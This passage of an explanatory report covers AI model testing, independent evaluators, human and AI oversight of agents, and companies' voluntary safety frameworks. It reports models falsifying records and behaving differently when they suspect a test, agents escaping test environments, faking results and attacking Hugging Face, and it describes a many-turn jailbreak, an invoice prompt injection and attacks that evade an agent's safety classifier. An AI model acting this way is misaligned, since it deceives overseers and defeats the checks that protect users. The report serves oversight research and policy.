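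Later training, which included alignment training, had mixed effects. In a test that strongly pushed the model to falsify records, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about how the test worked or who might be checking fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned not to write such reasoning down. In a test where a high score would cause the model to lose some of its abilities, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and the same kind of reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI describes such cases as rare.

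Training a model to behave better can make it harder to test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo said that some of the alignment training in its work with OpenAI had at least doubled evaluation awareness, meaning how often the model recognizes that it is being tested. The Decoder reports that Needham and colleagues proposed measuring evaluation awareness separately in future tests. This would help readers judge how far to trust a good result, though counting only the suspicions that models write down would miss any they don't. A bad result is still useful, because a model that cheats when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more honest elsewhere.

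### Could any test certify a model?

Even if a model can't tell that it is being tested, testers can try only a tiny sample of what users might type. Suppose they try 10,000 prompts and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none is (1−p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p is above about 0.03%. So they can be 95% confident that the model fails fewer than about three times in 10,000. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day could have 30,000 failures daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, they would need about three billion tests without a failure.

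This assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones. Attackers search for prompts that make the model fail, and long conversations make that easier. For example, a model might play a helpful character 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. If each line of an attacker's prompt is twice as likely to appear in a conversation with the malicious character as in one with the helpful character, each line doubles the odds of getting the malicious one. After ten lines, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, so the malicious character answers 91% of the time. If its initial share were one in a million instead of 1%, the attacker would need only about 13 more lines to reach the same odds.

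The attack fails if training removes the malicious character altogether or a monitor stops the conversation before the tenth line. Safe models may still be possible, but the example shows that a low failure rate on short prompts doesn't guarantee good behaviour on long ones.

People sometimes draw the same excessive conclusion from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in the 1950s. The theorem shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, except for trivial properties that all programs have or none do. So nobody can write a universal alignment checker, but engineers don't need one, because they can prove things about particular programs and design programs that are easy to check.

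Testing every possible input to a language model is impractical. A maximum input length makes the number of inputs finite, but a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments and a limit of 1,000 fragments still allow about 10^5,000 of them. A proof could cover every input without testing each one, but it would need a precise statement of what to prove, and nobody has expressed "serious help with a biological weapon" as a formula.

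### Safety cases and computing thresholds

Because no single test is enough, developers can combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. They start with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not seriously help anyone make a biological weapon", then break it into smaller claims that evidence can support, such as that the model lacks the knowledge, that its safeguards block dangerous requests, or that it reliably refuses them. A reviewer can then challenge each of these claims separately.

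As models learn more biology, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge. They have to rely on safeguards and on the model's tendencies, which are harder to measure. A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but an official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the danger that destroyed it.

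Lawmakers also have to decide which developers should do this work. Several have based this decision on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks, and California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments (tokens) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the European threshold.

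A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity bills. The model's behavior can't change the figure. But training compute measures the resources used in training, not how dangerous the model is. At the rate algorithms have been improving, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 10²⁵ in just over two years. A small model can also learn from a large one's answers, or gain ability by reasoning for longer after training. Training compute is therefore useful for deciding which developers to examine, but it's a poor guide to whether a model is safe.

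### Letting evaluators into the building

Traditional auditors compare a company's claims with the records it gives them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions.

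Auditors learn more when they can attack the safeguards. METR lists two exercises in 2026 in which its staff spent three weeks trying to get past the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. A Redwood Research employee took part in the second exercise. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model may do harm inside the company before its release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and models' awareness that they are being tested distorts the results. Embedded evaluators could help with all three problems because they can watch training, read internal records and talk to staff.

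Amodei wants such evaluators to report incidents, verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. By October 2026, six METR employees had workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture. Its two main requirements for evaluators are expertise and independence, which includes not owning shares in the company they evaluate. METR fits this description fairly well, since it takes no payment for its evaluations apart from free access to models. Accenture is a more awkward choice because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over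 five years.

METR published its first results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Access to private documents gave outsiders more detail than Anthropic's public statement. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's best estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

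The public still can't check most of METR's reasoning. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But Anthropic kept the right to remove non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the cuts were meant to protect information that could help other developers go faster, which is a respectable reason when developers are racing. METR could share its main conclusions freely and state when they depended on missing evidence. Amodei's complaint about Anthropic's own reports, that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to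 Understand His Models*), is now less true but still partly true.

Amodei's precedent, the supervisors who work inside large banks, differs from METR's arrangement in most respects other than access.

| | METR at Anthropic | Federal supervisors at a large American bank |
|---|---|---|
| Why they are there | Anthropic invited them | The law requires it |
| What they can see | Much of what employees can see | Whatever records they need for an examination |
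| What the public sees | Published reports, with redactions | Very little, because findings are confidential |
| What they can do about a problem | Report it | Order the bank to fix it, fine it or restrict its business |

Bank supervisors can be effective while keeping their findings secret because they can act on what they find. METR's main power is publicity, so redactions weaken it much more. But legal powers aren't sufficient on their own. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve concluded in its review that supervisors had seen some of the problems but hadn't pushed hard enough for the bank to fix them.

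### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

Outsiders also need to check what developers claim after something goes wrong. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that companies keep systematic records of such incidents and that independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, some by breaking out of test environments, faking results or hiding what they had done. This count doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

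According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned repairs would remove the cause. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas Wijk and colleagues had six days on site at OpenAI.

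A harmful action doesn't prove that a model is misaligned. An agent may delete a file because it misunderstood an instruction, for example. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when people have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. The causes of the Hugging Face attack were less benign, but establishing what the agents were trying to do required access to their private reasoning. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing incident reports leave out this kind of evidence because they mostly rely on public data.

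### Who should have written the standards?

Technical AI governance research develops tools for checking and enforcing rules about AI. The Belfer Center's *Technical AI Governance Research* describes a Harvard lab whose recent project, the AI Observatory, collected 85,633 turns of conversation from people who had agreed to share them, to find out how people use AI without relying on company reports. Anthropic's method of analysing usage would have filtered out 48% of these conversations. A regulator that relied on that method could miss a great deal of personal use.

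The field's main open tasks include the following:

- Researchers need to turn legal phrases such as "serious help" into tests that will still work on next year's models.
- Auditors need ways to examine a model without being able to copy its weights, and without revealing their test questions to the developer.
- Customers and regulators need to know that the model a company is running is the one the auditors tested. A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that two files match, but not which file is answering a customer's questions.
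- Inspectors need to verify how much computation a training run used without learning the company's methods, and to find training runs that nobody reported.

Progress on these tasks would make better standards possible. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund the evaluators.

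One explanation is that safety researchers spent years developing tests and warning about risks but never agreed on a standard that a government could adopt. METR's experience gives this some support, since it had no established template to follow when it assessed the risks from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

The other explanation is that developers and governments didn't want standards. METR sent suggestions to American government agencies in 2023 and 2024, and in 2025 it published its views on what companies should disclose. But in January 2025 President Trump revoked an order that had required developers to report safety test results to the government. METR could also insist on little in the four-company assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR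 also objected to few redactions and left out some unflattering claims, partly to protect its relationships with the companies. It stands by its conclusions, and says it left out such claims only when they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

Each explanation fits some of the missing standards. Specifying which documents an evaluator may read, who pays, or when a company may redact a finding doesn't require a scientific breakthrough. Banks and their regulators settled similar questions long ago, so the lack of such rules for AI has more to do with reluctance. But researchers don't yet have a reliable way to test how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being watched.

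## Can human overseers do what is asked of them?

Outside auditors may examine a model before its release, but once it is in use, the last check is usually a person who reviews its work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 AI agent systems in use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Many laws and company rules also depend on human review.

### What European law expects

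Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or forms part of a medical device. An office agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the overseers must be able to:

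- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can make exceptions for policing and border control.

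These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that took effect on 27 July that year, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, Steptoe, says they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Article 14 gives people the chance to catch mistakes but sets no minimum for how many they must catch. It names automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers must enable people to be aware of it. But people who know about automation bias still suffer from it.

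### Checking a machine's advice

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 such policies and found that 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven demanded "meaningful" human input. An agency can get around the first kind by having somebody click a button to approve the machine's decisions. Discretion helps only if people know when to override the machine, and most of the evidence suggests they don't. Police in London, for example, thought a face recognition system's matches were right three times as often as they were. None of the policies defined "meaningful", and explaining an algorithm's advice can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

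Some of the evidence is positive. Green mentions that staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But policymakers often allow a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, so if the check doesn't work, the policy may do more harm than good.

Experiments give a better idea of how large automation bias can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Users might stop trusting a real product that was wrong this often, so these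 figures are better evidence that experts can be misled than of how often this happens in hospitals.

Training didn't stop AI errors from misleading physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictitious patients, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. Physicians offered recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 14 percentage points lower, after adjustment, than those offered error-free ones.

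Doctors may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those who didn't, which suggests they weren't simply copying its assessments. But this doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious mistake.

### Approving an agent's actions

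An agent, unlike an adviser, can act on its own mistakes, so developers often make it ask for permission first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent reconciling invoices for a user who wants the auditor to see only summary totals. A malicious note in one document tricks the agent into copying the raw invoices into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request itself shows that the report contains the raw invoices.

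Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary permission prompt, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. The best display, which showed the original instructions and stated what the action would do in light of earlier steps, reduced this to 24.2%. It also raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. A plain log with the same facts reduced approvals of unsafe requests to 32.5%, so most of the benefit came from the extra information. The study was too small to show that the better layout helped.

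People also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones, and approved 46.1% of the seven.

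A third group could write rules in advance, but its members mostly told the agent to ask for permission, then approved two-thirds of the overreach it asked about. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone in the first group allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, that group's approval rate falls to 32%.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), programmers did no better with finished work. A coding agent gave 36 participants solutions, some with hidden defects that the supplied checks didn't catch. The participants were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They still failed to fix 43 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of those cases they were confident that their solution met the requirements. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but frequent users of AI agents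 had no advantage. A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct solution came in between.

In the largest of these experiments, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved or blocked an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, compared with 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also approve 97% of its permission prompts. People stop reading these prompts because most of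 them are probably harmless.

Others turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. People review some other decisions more actively. For example, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but it seems better to ask people about a few important decisions than about every command.

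### Who takes the blame?

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame, even if the operator had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator may similarly protect the technology and the people who chose it by absorbing the blame.

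Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after face recognition software falsely matched him. The three companies behind the software blamed the police investigation, as did the police chief, who called the work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the investigators should have been more careful, but they hadn't decided to use such an error-prone system.

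The same thing could happen to the clerk who approves the office agent's payments. At the speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, checking 400 payments a day would take the clerk about 1.8 hours with the ordinary prompt and 3.7 hours with the best display. A manager who allows two hours has in effect chosen the ordinary prompt, which is the worse check, but the record of a fraudulent payment will contain only the clerk's approval.

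### More than anyone can read

Even a careful reviewer with a good display has limited time. At one minute each, reading the agents' 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident would take about 1,167 hours, or 29 40-hour weeks. OpenAI would have needed 146 people to finish in one eight-hour day, and each would have seen only a small part of the conversation.

An AI monitor can shorten the list. Suppose that 70 of the messages contained something a person needed to know, and a monitor flagged 95% of those and 1% of the rest. A reviewer would then need 13 hours to read about 770 messages, roughly 700 of them false alarms. If the reviewer became tired and recognised only 60% of the real problems flagged, the monitor and reviewer together would catch about 40 of the 70.

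### How AI can help people judge AI

Some work is too hard for a person to judge even with plenty of time. Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems debate before a human judge. Suppose an argument rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on for six levels. To check everything, a judge would have to examine a million claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks the weakest claim at each level, so the judge has to check only one at the end. This should make lying a losing strategy, as long as the honest debater can find the flaw.

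In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels to reveal. In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested debates between language models about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. But the debaters could quote from the story, so they had evidence that the judges lacked. The same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that when debaters and judge had the same information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

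Debate can also fail if a dishonest debater produces a long argument with a mistake that nobody can locate. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which of a thousand steps is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will almost certainly miss the mistake.

AI-written critiques are simpler, because one model points out possible faults in another's work. In 2022, OpenAI researchers found that critiques helped people notice about 50% more flaws in summaries. By 2024, the company had a model that caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, though it also reported some that didn't exist.

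Recent evidence from medicine is encouraging. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI saw ChatGPT recommendations, half of which were wrong. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light showing how three other models rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the traffic light.

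Help of this kind can backfire. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

The third method is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak model labels examples, sometimes wrongly, and a strong model trains on those labels. Researchers hope the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the mistakes. For example, if the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with perfect labels, a strong model that scores 80% with the weak model's labels has recovered two-thirds of the gap. In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 with labels from a model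 about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks, GPT-4 usually performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but well below its own ability. The method did much worse at learning which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to what alignment requires. Measuring success also required correct answers, which nobody will have for work that no human can judge.

All three methods become less reliable as the gap between overseer and system grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues estimated how often weaker models would successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. At a gap of 400 Elo points, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52% of the time in debate and at most 14% in the other three games, one of which involved finding a backdoor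 hidden in code.

### Does AI oversight replace human oversight?

Automated help can restore human oversight or replace it, depending on who makes the decision. If a clerk learns from an AI's critique that a supplier's bank account has changed, the clerk can phone the supplier and catch a fraud they would otherwise have missed. This restores oversight because the clerk still makes the decision. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks each command and the user no longer sees most of them, so the classifier mostly replaces human oversight.

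For routine commands, replacing human overseers looks like an improvement. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed its testers. Anthropic was testing its own product, but the difference between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss for that reason.

Adding the human reviewers back would have helped very little. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked only six of those. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have blocked about 16. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, and a person who sees only what the AI lets through may be a much weaker second safeguard than you would expect from their overall catch rate.

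AI monitors have their own weaknesses. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with actions designed to get past it, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed about 20% of the time. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to step in at a difficult moment, perhaps after hours of not paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People may do this better than the testers did if such reviews are rare and they have enough time.

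People can also oversee the monitor instead of each action. Green wants government agencies to publish evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to let the public approve or reject it. A company could collect such evidence by planting fake bad payments among the real ones and counting how many the monitor and the clerk each catch, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine. But this tests only for problems that somebody has thought of, and a capable monitor may recognise the fakes and check them more carefully than real payments.

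## Do companies keep safety promises that no law enforces?

Many safeguards depend on people inside a company acting on bad news, even when acting is expensive. For example, a reviewer who catches a bad payment achieves little if the manager ignores the report. Most of the commitments AI developers have made to act on bad news are voluntary. Developers have kept many of the promises that cost little, but they have mostly weakened their promises to stop development or made them depend on what competitors do.

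### Chernobyl and Challenger

The idea of safety culture comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used the phrase in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl disaster. In 1991 the group defined an organisation as having a safety culture if its characteristics and its people's attitudes ensure that safety issues get the attention they deserve, as an overriding priority.

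This applies to managers and regulators as much as to operators. The group's first report put most of the blame for Chernobyl on the operators, who had broken rules and disabled safety systems. In 1992 the group shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design, including faults that Soviet specialists had known about but hadn't properly explained to the operators. It also found a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

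*The Challenger Launch Decision*, a 1996 book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how such a culture develops. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986 because hot gas leaked past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in a booster rocket. All seven people on board died. The original design didn't allow for any damage to these rings. When engineers found some after a flight in 1981, they studied it and decided the safety margin was large enough, so flights continued. Later flights caused more damage, and each time the engineers expanded what they considered acceptable to include it.

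Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was incomplete, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers. The managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, and after five years of successful flights they had come to see damaged rings as normal. Vaughan argues that they weren't knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of similarly treating falling foam as normal.

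OpenAI's response before the attack on Hugging Face partly fits this pattern. Nothing terrible happened after staff first saw the agents' message board in May, so by June it may have looked ordinary. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is evidence for a less innocent explanation. A company that has stopped noticing warnings needs reviewers who aren't used to them, but if its executives notice warnings and dismiss them, someone needs the power to overrule the executives.

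### Does a good culture prevent accidents?

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began studying organisations that run dangerous systems with few accidents, including American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. On the carriers, they found that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck could stop a landing. When a problem developed quickly, whoever knew most about it made the decisions, whatever their rank. Officers also rewarded people for admitting mistakes. In one case, a sailor who reported losing a tool on deck was commended, although the search for it had forced aircraft to land elsewhere.

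These studies describe good practice well, but they are weak evidence that the practices caused the good safety records. The researchers chose organisations that already had few accidents and didn't compare them with similar ones that had many. The political scientist Scott Sagan later examined the safety of American nuclear weapons, which seemed to have an excellent record, and found a long list of near-disasters. Carrier crews also repeat much the same operations thousands of times, whereas AI developers change their most dangerous systems every few months.

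Surveys allow better comparisons. Researchers ask employees whether, for example, their managers put safety ahead of deadlines, then compare the answers with accident records. Workplaces where employees describe a stronger safety culture tend to have fewer injuries. But when Jeremy Beus and colleagues combined many of these studies in 2010, they found that past injuries predicted the answers better than the answers predicted future injuries. So part of the link probably exists because accidents lower employees' opinion of their employer's safety culture. The link is also modest. A correlation of 0.3, for instance, would mean that culture scores account for 9% of the variation in injuries.

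Nuclear power is a closer comparison to AI because serious accidents are rare. A 2014 study of 63 American nuclear sites found that those with better safety culture scores did better on several safety measures in the same year, though the results for the following year were weaker. Because there were no meltdowns, the study relied on indirect measures such as unplanned shutdowns. This evidence makes safety culture worth improving, but nobody can say how much a given improvement would lower the risk of a catastrophe, and there is no comparable data for AI companies.

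### How a safety framework is meant to work

A safety framework tries to make good decisions less dependent on culture, by settling them before there is a launch date to protect. It has four parts:

1. A capability threshold describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon.
2. Tests show whether a model has reached the threshold or is getting close.
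3. The framework lists the safeguards that a model past the threshold needs, such as filters on its answers and better protection against theft of its weights.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds the model back or stops developing it.

The first three parts have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released the model with the stronger safeguards that its framework required, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. But Anthropic writes these rules itself, and about a week earlier it had made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems.

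The fourth part is the hardest to keep. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. No leading company is known to have halted development because of this promise.

### What happened to the promises to stop

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, whatever its competitors did. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Time magazine, Anthropic would now consider a delay if its leaders believed both that it led the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

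Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. The company had hoped governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not. Some of the safeguards for the most capable models, such as security against determined foreign governments, looked almost impossible for one company alone. And if a careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

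The last reason is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. Competition was the main reason to make a promise in advance, so citing competition to withdraw it suggests that the promise couldn't serve its purpose. A company that drops a promise to stop may still slow down, however. Nine months later, Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait and postponed a training run, which no version of its framework had required.

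OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. The April 2025 version added that OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that relaxing the requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

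These conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause still lets the least careful competitor influence everyone else's standards. Suppose one company blocks 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI blocks 99%. OpenAI could drop to 90% and still be much more protective than that company, and a third developer with a similar clause could then cite both companies to justify lowering its own safeguards.

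Google DeepMind promised less from the start. Under its May 2024 framework, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise testing. The 2025 revision presented its security levels as recommendations for the whole field, and argued that one company's precautions lose much of their value if others don't adopt them. This argument is reasonable for security, because a thief needs only one poorly protected model. It's less convincing for filters on a company's own product, which prevent some harm whatever other companies do.

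### Scoring companies on their promises

Companies made simpler promises before these frameworks existed. In 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems' safety and security, and sixteen companies eventually signed up to eight commitments. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) treats the 2023 commitments as a forerunner of the current administration's approach.

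In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues checked how well the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that each company had met them. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The average for protecting unreleased model weights was among the lowest, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises. A company that kept every promise but published evidence for only half of them would score about the same as one that kept half and published evidence for all of those. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to withhold details. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose how they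 are meeting them, in a form that outsiders can verify.

The AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, measures more broadly how well companies manage risk. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, from current harms to whistleblowing policies, partly by sending the companies a questionnaire. Eight independent experts then graded eight companies on the American school scale. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans.

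These grades are open to fair objections. The institute campaigns for limits on AI development, and it chose both the indicators and the panel. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether a published plan deserves a C or a D. The grading also favors companies that answer questionnaires and publish long documents, which may be unfair to Chinese developers with different disclosure habits. The low marks for existential safety are harder to dismiss, because Christiano and Perez, who have worked at the leading companies, also say nobody has a reliable solution.

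OpenAI got the highest score in one of these exercises and shared the highest grade in the other, but its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Neither exercise was presented as a way to predict such failures, and a customer or regulator who treated either result as a measure of safety in practice would have been mistaken.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a new set of commitments. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), which also cites reports that Meta's chief executive wrote the draft.

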